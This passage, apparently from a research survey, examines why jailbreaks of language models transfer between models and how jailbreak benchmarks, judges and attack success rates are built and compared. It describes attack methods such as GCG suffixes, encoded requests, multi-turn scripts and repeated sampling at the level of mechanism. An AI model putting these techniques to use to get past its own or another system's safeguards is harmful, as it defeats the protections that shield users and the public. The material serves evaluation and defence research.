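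An intervention within Llama 3.2 gave modest support. Changing GCG to favour a larger push raised its success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but lowered it to about 1% at the two strongest.

Even if the push away from refusal predicted transfer everywhere, it would only partly explain it. A string that moves a model away from refusal will naturally tend to get past its refusals, but that doesn't explain why a string built on Llama would also move Qwen away from refusal. Similar representations in the two models could explain this.

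### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers one explanation, which it calls mismatched generalization. A model first learns from a wide range of text, including rare languages and codes, and then receives safety training on a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. For example, a model trained to refuse plain English requests for the secret of the vanishing coin trick might explain it when asked in Morse code.

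The researchers also describe competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, harmless-looking instructions about the form of an answer can make the model unlikely to begin with a refusal. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one such attack, it produced no harmful answers, so its effect depended on what the instructions asked for. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, against models that included GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

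Either idea could explain transfer even if the models' internals don't closely match. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so they may leave gaps in the same places. If so, a request in Morse code should transfer only to models that can read Morse code, and an attack should stop transferring to a model once its developer has closed the gap.

Mismatched generalization is hard to test because it can explain almost any jailbreak after the fact. Outsiders rarely know what a model's safety training contained, so they can describe any successful attack as something the training missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the idea more testable by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually. If the combination works, the model's defences have failed to extend to it, though the combination may also just be a stronger attack.

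Evidence from inside one model gives some support to the competing-objectives explanation. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) disabled individual attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of the text a model draws on, in Llama 2 7B. Disabling some heads made attacks succeed more often, so these heads seem to help the model refuse. Disabling others made attacks succeed less often, and these seem to help it continue the text. Researchers would need to find a similar division in other models to explain why attacks transfer.

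Angell and colleagues argue that their results reflect something deeper than poorly generalizing safety training, but the two explanations are compatible. How far a refusal generalizes presumably depends on which other inputs the model represents as similar, so two models with similar representations and similar safety training should have similar gaps in what they refuse.

#### How much comes from the training data

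If models inherit their weaknesses from their training data and safety training, two models trained in the same way should fall to the same attacks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested this on 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They started from 25 pretraining datasets, with three separate training runs on each, and made two safety-trained versions of every resulting model, using the same examples in a different order. Each version then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

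For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often one model failed to refuse each prompt with how often the other did, correcting for random variation in the answers. They also took the prompts that one model answered at least 90% of the time and counted how many the other also answered at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over |
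|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Training models on the same data made surprisingly little difference. Even repeating a run with the same data order and starting weights produced models that correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other. Tiny numerical differences during training were apparently enough to change which prompts worked. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run of the same data only 27% of the time.

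Yet models trained on different data still largely agreed. Some of this agreement reflects strong templates and requests that every model often fails to refuse. The models also shared a design and safety training, so the 0.779 may be higher than it would be for models from different companies. When Chang and colleagues switched to other safety data, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs barely changed. But to learn how much safety training contributes to shared weaknesses, they would have to compare models across the two sets of safety data.

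The models had at most a billion parameters, and the judge missed many refusals, so the exact values may not hold for commercial systems. But human labels of answers from four of the models also showed closer agreement within a run than between runs. An attack is probably more likely to transfer if it relies on weaknesses that most models share than if it exploits accidents of a single training run.

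### Attacks fitted too closely to one model

An optimiser such as GCG keeps whichever change works best on its source model, even if that change depends on the model's exact weights rather than on a weakness it shares with other models. Lin, Li and colleagues argue that this is why many attacks fail to transfer. To look for this effect in a worked example, they removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's interpretation of the prompt's intent.

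On Llama 2 7B, the source model, a GCG string accounted for 63% of this influence, which left little for the request itself. On Llama 2 13B, the string's share fell to 35%, and the share of the text that PAIR added around the same request fell from 67% to 43%. Swapping the two halves of the GCG string cut its share on the source model to 40%, so its effect depended on the precise order of its words and symbols.

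Lin, Li and colleagues conclude that the target model refuses because it can again focus on the harmful words. Their figures support only part of this conclusion. The inserted string clearly loses influence, but the harmful words gain no more influence than neutral ones such as "how" and "to". The example also covers only one request on two models.

As a further test, they built an attack that replaces neutral words in the request with similar ones and adds no long passage. Across AdvBench, the influence of individual words differed between the source and target models about a seventh as much as with GCG, and the attack transferred better. This fits their explanation, but an attack that barely changes the request would probably show less variation even if the explanation were wrong.

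Attackers trained to carry out multi-turn jailbreaks can also work much better on the model they were trained against than on others. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an attacker trained against Qwen2.5 7B averaged 90.9% attack success on that model and 42.1% on models it hadn't trained against. Training one attacker against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B improved its transfer between model families, as one would expect if a second target discourages tricks that work only on the first. *PsychJail* (2026), which trains attackers to use persuasion, also found that transfer depended on how robust the training target was.

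Other conversations transfer well without such training. Lin, Lin and colleagues, who developed ICON, replayed prompts that had worked on Claude 4.5 and succeeded 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. Prompts from GPT-4o succeeded less often on Qwen-Max, at 67.9%. The researchers attribute the high rates to a deference to authority that language models share, and the lower one to Qwen's own filtering. Both explanations are plausible, but replay rates can't confirm either. Removing the appeals to authority while keeping the rest of each conversation would better test the first.

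### From single prompts to shots and conversations

Angell and colleagues studied only single prompts with single responses, on open-weight models, so applying their result to many-shot prompts, conversations or closed models is an inference. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery excluded multi-turn and many-shot attacks from their experiments, and warned that many-shot attacks might work through quite different processes.

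Chen and colleagues saw prompts drift towards harmless ones as they added shots, which resembles the way other jailbreaks weaken the internal signal of harmfulness. This gives some reason to expect that models that represent text more similarly need similar numbers of shots, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

The 2026 studies examine model similarity and conversational attacks separately. Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity but mostly transferred optimised strings, while *Not All Turns Matter* and *PsychJail* ran conversations on several models and compared success rates. A direct test would send the same many-shot prompts to many pairs of models and check whether representation similarity predicts which prompts work on both, after accounting for how vulnerable each model is to attacks in general.

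Conversations are harder to test this way because the contexts soon differ between models, and giving every model the same replies would no longer test a real conversation. Researchers could instead let each model write its own replies and measure similarity again after every turn. That would show whether an attack transfers because two models are similar from the start or because the conversation makes them more similar.

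## How jailbreak benchmarks are built and scored

Most of the success rates given so far come from benchmarks. A jailbreak benchmark has five parts: a list of behaviours, a way of producing attacks, a configuration for the target model, a judge, and a figure that sums up the verdicts. Changing any of them can change the success rate of the same attack on the same model.

### Three benchmarks from 2024

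*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. Researchers had overlooked one difference between them, the length of the target model's reply. Many papers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and changing the length at which replies were cut off could shift the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens. It also has the target model choose the most probable token at every step, so that the same prompt should always get the same answer.

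HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 400 are text and 110 include an image. Of the text behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with background material, such as a profile of a person to whom the model should write a misleading message. The researchers tried to leave out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, because a model that answers those isn't necessarily unsafe. They also kept 410 behaviours for testing and asked developers not to tune attacks or defences on them.

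For a behaviour $y$, HarmBench defines the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i', y),$$

where $x_i'$ is the target's answer to the $i$-th of $N$ attack prompts, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This is a share of prompts. If an attack writes ten prompts for every behaviour and two of each ten work, the formula gives 20%, but a researcher who counts behaviours with at least one success will report 100%. With one prompt per behaviour the two figures are the same.

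*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) focuses on making results repeatable. It lists only 100 behaviours, but it also provides the prompts that attacks produced, the target's system prompt and chat template, the scoring code and a public leaderboard. Other researchers can use the published prompts to rerun an old attack or apply a new judge to it without having to rebuild the attack.

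*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge designed to account for empty jailbreaks, in which the target doesn't refuse but says nothing useful. The judge gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply on how convincing and specific it is. A long, polite refusal therefore scores zero, whereas it can earn points for its detail under AutoAdv's formula. In the paper's tests, StrongREJECT's scores were closer to human ratings than those of earlier automated judges.

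### Scripted conversations and live attackers

Benchmarks for multi-turn attacks also differ in where the user's messages come from. Some use a live attacker, a program such as Crescendo or X-Teaming that writes new messages for each target. Others use a fixed set of scripts and send each script's user messages in order. The target still writes its own replies, but they don't affect the next message.

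The best-known fixed set of multi-turn jailbreaks is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack models protected by some of the strongest defences of the time. On HarmBench behaviours, the testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported attack success rates in the single digits. MHJ contains 537 jailbreak conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

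The single-digit rates came from automated attacks that sent one message, so the comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns. It shows that the defences were much weaker than their published results suggested, but not whether human skill or the conversation made the difference. The 70% rate also came from people who could see each reply and react to it, so replaying their messages on another model is a weaker attack.

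Programs can write jailbreak scripts in large numbers. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, used GPT-5 to fill two five-message templates with 1,500 topics, 1,000 on illegal activities and 500 on offensive content. Each script starts with a neutral question and ends with the harmful request. They sent the last message both at the end of the conversation and on its own, which measures the effect of the conversation history. For illegal activities, the history raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 33.5% on GPT-4o Mini and from 27.4% to 59.4% on GPT-4o. For offensive content, it lowered GPT-4o's rate from 73.8% to 66.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a harmful answer, with or without the history.

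Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that Gemini's safety system judges a harmful request independently of the earlier conversation. That may be true, but the scripts cover 1,500 topics using only two templates, so they are closer to two distinct attacks than to 1,500, and a model that recognises both templates will resist nearly every script. More varied scripts from a later benchmark, MultiBreak, succeeded about two thirds of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family.

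#### How MultiBreak selects its scripts

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, wanted both scale and variety. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripts of two to six messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. They pooled the goals from 14 published collections, removed near-duplicates, and trained open-weight models to write scripts for them. The program then repeats a selection loop:

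1. A trained model writes scripts of several lengths for each goal that still lacks a successful one.
2. Several target models answer each script, and judges give every answer a yes or a no.
3. The program computes the share of yes verdicts, their standard deviation, and how close the script is in meaning to the goal.
4. It discards scripts that have drifted from the goal. It accepts the others if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes. If a script falls short but its verdicts are mixed (a standard deviation of at least 0.2), another model rewrites it and the program tests it again. It discards the rest.
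5. Accepted scripts join the training data, their goals leave the pool, and the script-writing models train again.

With four targets and two judges, each script gets eight verdicts and needs six yeses to pass. The standard deviation of the verdicts is meant to identify borderline scripts, but a single yes among eight gives 0.33, so in practice a script that stays on the subject gets a second chance unless it fails completely.

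The loop also makes the benchmark's success rates hard to interpret. Llama Guard scored MultiBreak's scripts as successful 83.3% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 29.3% for MHJ. But Llama Guard was also one of the judges used to select the scripts, so scripts that it wrongly scored as successful were more likely to be included. GPT-4o-mini, the other model used for selection, put the rate at only 26.6%, three points above its rate for an older set called CoSafe. Two newer judges not used for selection gave 73.5% and 43.9%. MultiBreak still did better than the older sets on most targets under these two judges, so its advantage isn't just an artefact of the selection, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

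The same caution applies to the comparison with live attackers. With one attempt each on GPT-4.1 mini, MultiBreak's scripts succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the live attacker X-Teaming and 38.0% for ActorAttack, another live attacker. The live attackers started from the goals alone, while MultiBreak's scripts had already been filtered to keep those that worked on other models.

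#### What a script can't do

A scripted attack can't rephrase a message after a refusal or follow up on an unexpected answer, but the conversation can still read naturally. When a model rated conversations for natural flow, MultiBreak's scripted ones scored higher than ActorAttack's live ones on GPT-4.1 mini and slightly lower on Llama 3.1 8B. These ratings don't measure how well an attack recovers when a conversation goes wrong.

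Fixed sets also become less reliable once they are public, because developers can train on them, and a low success rate may then mean that a new model has learned those particular scripts. When Song and colleagues replayed MHJ on GPT-5, its scripts succeeded 8.7% of the time according to Llama Guard. They then ran their own loop against gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weight model, and obtained 880 new scripts, which succeeded 32.4% of the time on GPT-5 under the same judge. New scripts apparently succeed more often, though this set also differed from MHJ in its goals and in how the researchers had selected it.

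Sending every target model the same fixed set of messages allows a more controlled comparison, but a live attacker better tests what a determined person could achieve.

### From keywords to checklists

The simplest judge is a keyword check, like the one Foot-in-the-Door uses to detect refusals. It takes little compute and is consistent, but its results depend entirely on wording. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compared a keyword judge with GPT-4o-mini on 79 models. The keyword judge was more lenient, but the two ranked the models similarly.

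Other judges are models that take the request and the reply and output yes or no for whether the attack succeeded. Some researchers prompt a general-purpose model to do this. Mazeika and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and tested it on difficult cases: replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many classifiers in use at the time did badly on these. For copyrighted text, HarmBench checks directly whether the reply reproduces the protected passage, which requires no model judge.

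A graded judge gives a score, often from 1 to 5, which can show that an answer was partial. Someone still has to decide which scores count as a jailbreak, and the same score can mean different things in different tests. In MT-JailBench, a 4 means that the target engages with the request without fulfilling it. In ADVERSA, a 2026 test of three commercial models, a 4 means that the response contains actionable information, and it counts as a success.

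A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. In AMT-X, Shen and colleagues use five items for the final answer, three of which are critical. The answer must be complete, contain real details instead of placeholders, and give steps that a person could follow. Three models from different families debate the verdict over two rounds. One fills in the checklist, another attacks its conclusions and the third defends them, and a majority decides each item. If $c$ critical items and $m$ others pass, with $c$ at least 1, the score before rounding is

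$$7 + \min\bigl(3,\; 1.5(c-1) + 0.5m\bigr).$$

One critical item is therefore enough to reach the lenient threshold of 7, but the strict standard requires all three. This explains the gap between AMT-X's two success rates.

Suppose a tester asks about the vanishing coin. The target replies that it can't give away a performer's secret, but that magicians generally draw the audience's eyes to one hand while the coin stays in the other. The reply gives the principle of the trick without the grip or the timing. Plausible verdicts would be:

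| Judge | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | No refusal phrase | Fail, because of "can't" |
| Yes-or-no model | The target tried to explain the trick | Pass |
| Score from 1 to 5 | A complete answer, scored 5 | Fail, with a 3 |
| Lenient checklist | At least one critical item | Pass, because the method is real |
| Strict checklist | All three critical items | Fail, because the answer is incomplete and has no steps |

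Only the keyword judge misclassified the reply. The other four give different results because they use different definitions of success, and running them on better models would not change that.

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most answers fall into one class. If 95% of replies are refusals, a judge that always says "refusal" is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

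$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kumarappan and Mujoo report 98.0% agreement between their judge and human labels, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 89%. The judge is still good, but less nearly perfect than 98% suggests.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labeled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers from one dataset and 95.2% of 330 from another. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's single yes-or-no question reached only 85.5% on the second dataset.

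That second dataset contains no outright refusals, and people labeled only 73 of its answers as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge found about 55 of the 73 and wrongly counted about 30 other answers as successes. A judge can therefore get the overall success rate roughly right while being unreliable about which attacks worked. This one would report a rate of 26%, not far above the true 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

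*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results when it tested four judges on answers that people had labeled. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first dataset, fell to 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests.

The main reason is probably that the audit included only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded all the easy refusals and kept that judge's false alarms, which other judges are likely to misjudge too. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to all answers, but it matters for attacks that try thousands of prompts and stop at the first apparent success, because they also report only answers that a judge has flagged. The paper recommends collecting several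 flagged answers per behaviour before calling the attack a success.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the target model, so validating it on one model's answers doesn't establish how it will do on another's. In the human evaluation of MultiBreak, a GPT judge agreed with people on 91.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers but only 13.4% of the DeepSeek model's, most of which it wrongly called safe. Llama Guard did better on DeepSeek, at 77.2%, but flagged 60% of the answers that people considered harmless.

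To test judges on conversations, *ATTCK-R* (2026) had two doctoral students in cybersecurity label 300 samples. The best of three judges, gpt-oss-20b, had an F1 score of 86%, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 8B had 66% and 62%. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. Shen and colleagues checked their debating panel on only 34 labeled answers. It caught 19 of the 20 harmful ones but also flagged five of the 14 others. They treat this as a rough check, not as proof that the panel works.

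Human labels are also uncertain. The two students in *ATTCK-R* agreed on whether a violation had occurred with a kappa of 0.73. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on 76.0% of 288 answers, while a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with one of them on 82.3% and with the other on 81.2%. The model isn't necessarily a better judge than either person, because if one person is strict and the other lenient, a judge in between will agree with both more often than they agree with each other.

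#### When judges disagree with each other

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score every reply from 1 to 5. The same three models were also the targets, in 15 conversations with 112 scored replies. Claude and GPT gave the same score 60% of the time, Gemini and GPT 52%, and Claude and Gemini 41%.

They conclude that judges can't be assumed to be reliable in this setting. That is sensible, but the disagreements in their data are less worrying than the percentages suggest. Most were over whether a reply was a hard refusal, scored 1, or a soft one, scored 2, and neither counts as a jailbreak. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks, but four is too few to show much about how judges score borderline successes.

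The measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the responses. When Song and colleagues ran the CoSafe scripts on GPT-5, the success rate was 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences for conversations, also found only moderate correlations between judges, even those of the same style.

Taking a majority vote among judges doesn't help when they make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges almost all agreed with each other but mostly disagreed with the human labels.

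### The jailbreak tax

Even a judge that detects compliance perfectly doesn't measure the quality of the answer. HarmBench deliberately leaves quality out of its scoring. If a behaviour asks for a malicious program, an attempt counts as a success even when the code contains errors, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. This is the right rule for measuring whether the safeguards held, but it gives much less information about what an attacker gained.

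It is hard to check harmful answers for accuracy, since few people have the expertise and nobody should try out the instructions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making harmless questions forbidden. They instructed or fine-tuned models to refuse school mathematics, for example, and then used jailbreaks to get answers that they could mark as right or wrong. If a model answers a share $U_0$ of the questions correctly before it learns to refuse them, and a share $U_J$ of those it answers under attack, the jailbreak tax is

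$$\frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0}.$$

$U_J$ excludes refusals, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the attack's success rate. If accuracy drops from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, differed enormously between attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the prompt, reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics, enough to take a model from 90% of questions correct to about 7%. Since some attacks caused almost no loss, the refusal training can't have destroyed the knowledge, so the loss must come from the attack.

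A model told to refuse mathematics may not behave like one with real safety training, so the researchers also reworded mathematics problems to involve things like bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems without being told to. To make sure that the odd wording wasn't itself causing errors, the researchers replaced the bombs with unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could still solve.

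A more serious limit is that none of the eight attacks tested holds a real conversation with the target, so the jailbreak tax for Crescendo or X-Teaming is unknown. It could be low, since such attacks often end with a fairly plain question, or high if a long fictional set-up leads the model to invent details. Mathematics may also be a poor guide, because one wrong step ruins the answer, while a set of instructions can contain an error and still be useful.

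Accounting for the accuracy of answers can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack gets an answer 90% of the time and 20% of its answers are correct, while another gets an answer 40% of the time and 80% of its answers are correct. The first gets answers more than twice as often, but it gets correct answers to only 18% of requests, compared with 32% for the second.

A correct answer may also add nothing to what the attacker could have found anyway. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found that half were easy to answer that way, compared with none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with background material. A benchmark of requests that are easy to answer with a search can show that a model's refusals are weak, but it is a poor measure of how much the model would help someone do harm.

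## Comparing attack success rates fairly

Two attack success rates can both be accurate and still not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair comparison needs two rates that represent the same kind of quantity, each measured accurately. Jailbreak researchers violate the first condition when they give one attack a single try at each behaviour and another several hundred. The paper likens this to ranking two treatments by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other. Judges can cause either condition to fail, because they differ in what they count as success and in how often they are wrong.

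### Five attacks on GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of budget and judge separately in MT-JailBench, using 159 HarmBench behaviours. Their generous budget roughly follows each attack's original design and allows up to 50 interactions, enough for ActorBreaker to work through five actors. The limited budget allows ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations have at most five turns under either budget. The researchers counted successes in two ways, using either the attack's own judge or unanimous agreement among three judges: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the 1-to-5 score that the other attacks use.

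| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

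Crescendo ranks fourth of five attacks with its own judge and a generous budget, which is how most papers report an attack, but first with a limited budget and three judges.

Requiring three judges to agree lowered Chain of Attack's success rate by 43 points and Foot-in-the-Door's by 69. Cutting the budget after that lowered Chain of Attack's rate by only four more points and left Foot-in-the-Door's unchanged. The smaller budget had the larger effect on ActorBreaker, whose rate fell 34 points once it could no longer switch actors. The two changes contributed about equally to the drop in X-Teaming's rate.

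Which attack is stronger may also depend on the budget, meaning how many messages the attacker can send. Under three judges, X-Teaming leads Crescendo by about 8 points when both have the generous budget and trails by 7.5 when both have the limited one.

The pattern on GPT-5 was similar. Crescendo moved from last place to second even though its success rate fell from 24.1% to 18.3%, while Chain of Attack's rate fell from 81.1% to 11.3%.

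Requiring three judges to agree is a sensible check, but it favors some attacks over others. The 1-to-5 judge is generally the strictest of the three, so attacks that already use it should lose fewer successes when the other two are added. Foot-in-the-Door's more lenient judge may also have stopped it at partial answers before it had used all its messages. The 17.6% is therefore a fair measure of the answers it collected, but probably an underestimate of what it could have collected. However, Foot-in-the-Door's judge seems unusually lenient on that attack's answers, since the Chain of Attack judge is about as lenient on most attacks but passed fewer than half as many of them. All three judges were instructions given to the same model, GPT-4o, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

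Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of attacks even when the answers stay the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under a keyword judge, at 96.0%, and last under a judge that followed StrongREJECT's criteria, at 2.7%. Of 50 replies the researchers read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

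### Which gaps could be chance

A benchmark's behaviours are a sample of what an attacker might ask for, and a different sample would give a somewhat different rate. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ behaviours succeed, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 65% on 159 behaviours, this comes to 7.4 points either way. The gap between two attacks has a wider margin, about 10.5 points here, because both rates are uncertain. Applied to the results with a limited budget and three judges, the formula gives:

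| Comparison | Target | Gap (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo over Chain of Attack | GPT-4o | 22.6 | 10.6 |
| X-Teaming over Chain of Attack | GPT-4o | 15.1 | 10.9 |
| Crescendo over X-Teaming | GPT-4o | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| ActorBreaker over Foot-in-the-Door | GPT-4o | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| X-Teaming over Crescendo | GPT-5 | 6.9 | 9.0 |

It is reasonably certain that Chain of Attack ranks below Crescendo and X-Teaming. Crescendo's first place is less certain, as is X-Teaming's first place on GPT-5. Averaged over all four targets in the study, Crescendo's attack success rate is only three percentage points higher than X-Teaming's (48.8% versus 45.8%).

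These margins are calculated as if the two attacks had faced separate samples, but both faced the same 159 behaviours, so comparing them behaviour by behaviour would be a sharper test. Crescendo succeeded on 12 more behaviours than X-Teaming against GPT-4o, but the overall rates don't show how many behaviours had different outcomes. If there were only 30, with Crescendo alone succeeding on 21 and X-Teaming alone on nine, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. If there were 70, split 41 to 29, chance could easily explain it.

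The first table also shows signs of noise. Crescendo scored 5 points higher against GPT-4o with the smaller budget, a difference of eight behaviours. Fewer retries are unlikely to help an attack, so this difference is probably luck. It is two thirds the size of Crescendo's lead over the second-place attack.

Testing more behaviours would reduce the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many. A larger set of behaviours also wouldn't correct for a biased judge.

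### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Suppose an attack has a probability $p$ of succeeding on a behaviour each time it runs, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 50$, this is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The increase from 2% comes entirely from the extra tries, since the attack itself is unchanged.

That calculation assumes that every behaviour is equally hard. In reality an average of 2% per attempt can arise in several ways, and they look very different after 50 attempts:

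| Chance per attempt | Success rate after 1 attempt | Success rate after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every behaviour | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half of them, zero for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 100% for one in fifty, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% |

Converting a single-attempt success rate into a 50-attempt rate requires knowing how difficulty varies across requests. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna 7B, for example, an attack called DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response each. With five responses to each request, the rate rose to 66%, but it would have reached 85% if all the requests had been equally hard.

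The same experiment reversed a ranking. A rewriting attack scored 64% when it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, but 16% when limited to one search of five rounds. Its 32-point lead over DeepInception became a 50-point deficit. With only 50 requests, the margins of error are wide, but not wide enough to explain the reversal. However, the change both equalised the number of responses and removed four of the rewriting attack's five starting points.

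Published claims that one attack outperforms another have also relied on unequal numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses per request at each of 49 text-generation settings, 392 in all, and kept the best, while GCG had one response per request. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

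They then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models to see whether the unusual settings made the models less safe. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings. With the best of 49 responses, it rose with the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which can be enough for one of 49 responses to succeed.

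#### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise success rates this much, an attack given 50 tries should be compared with a plain request given 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one reply a successful jailbreak. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

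The two studies didn't use identical judges. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and the model had complied with 31% of the set when asked just once. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 was. But the 17 methods were tested on the same easy requests, and most did no better.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests from AdvBench. When they made each request once, none of the three judges found a successful answer. When they made each request 100 times, the keyword judge found at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80%, and the StrongREJECT-style judge for 50%. One author's informal reading put the figure at 42%. Repetition clearly gets some harmful answers out of this old model, but it also gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

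#### Curves in place of single figures

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the success rate at every budget up to some maximum, measured in calls to the target model. Every black-box attack must make these calls, outsiders can count them, and providers limit them or suspend accounts that send too many suspicious ones. An estimate of total computation would also cover the attacker model's work, but outsiders don't know how much computation a closed model uses per reply.

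They compared 11 attacks this way. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench behaviours, the tree search TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, against 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries random misspellings of the request. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. By the formula above, TAP's early lead is clear and Best-of-N's later lead is borderline. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls (85.0% to 54.5%), so the curves don't always cross.

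Some attacks call an attacker model as well as the target. One of these, ReNeLLM, had an average success rate of 98.7% over five targets and needed only about four calls to the target per behaviour, but it could call its attacker model many times before sending anything. No attack that used an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate, so He and colleagues report the two counts separately. All of their attacks send isolated prompts. In a conversation, each message to the target would have to count as a call, as interactions do in MT-JailBench.

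### Predicting success at larger budgets

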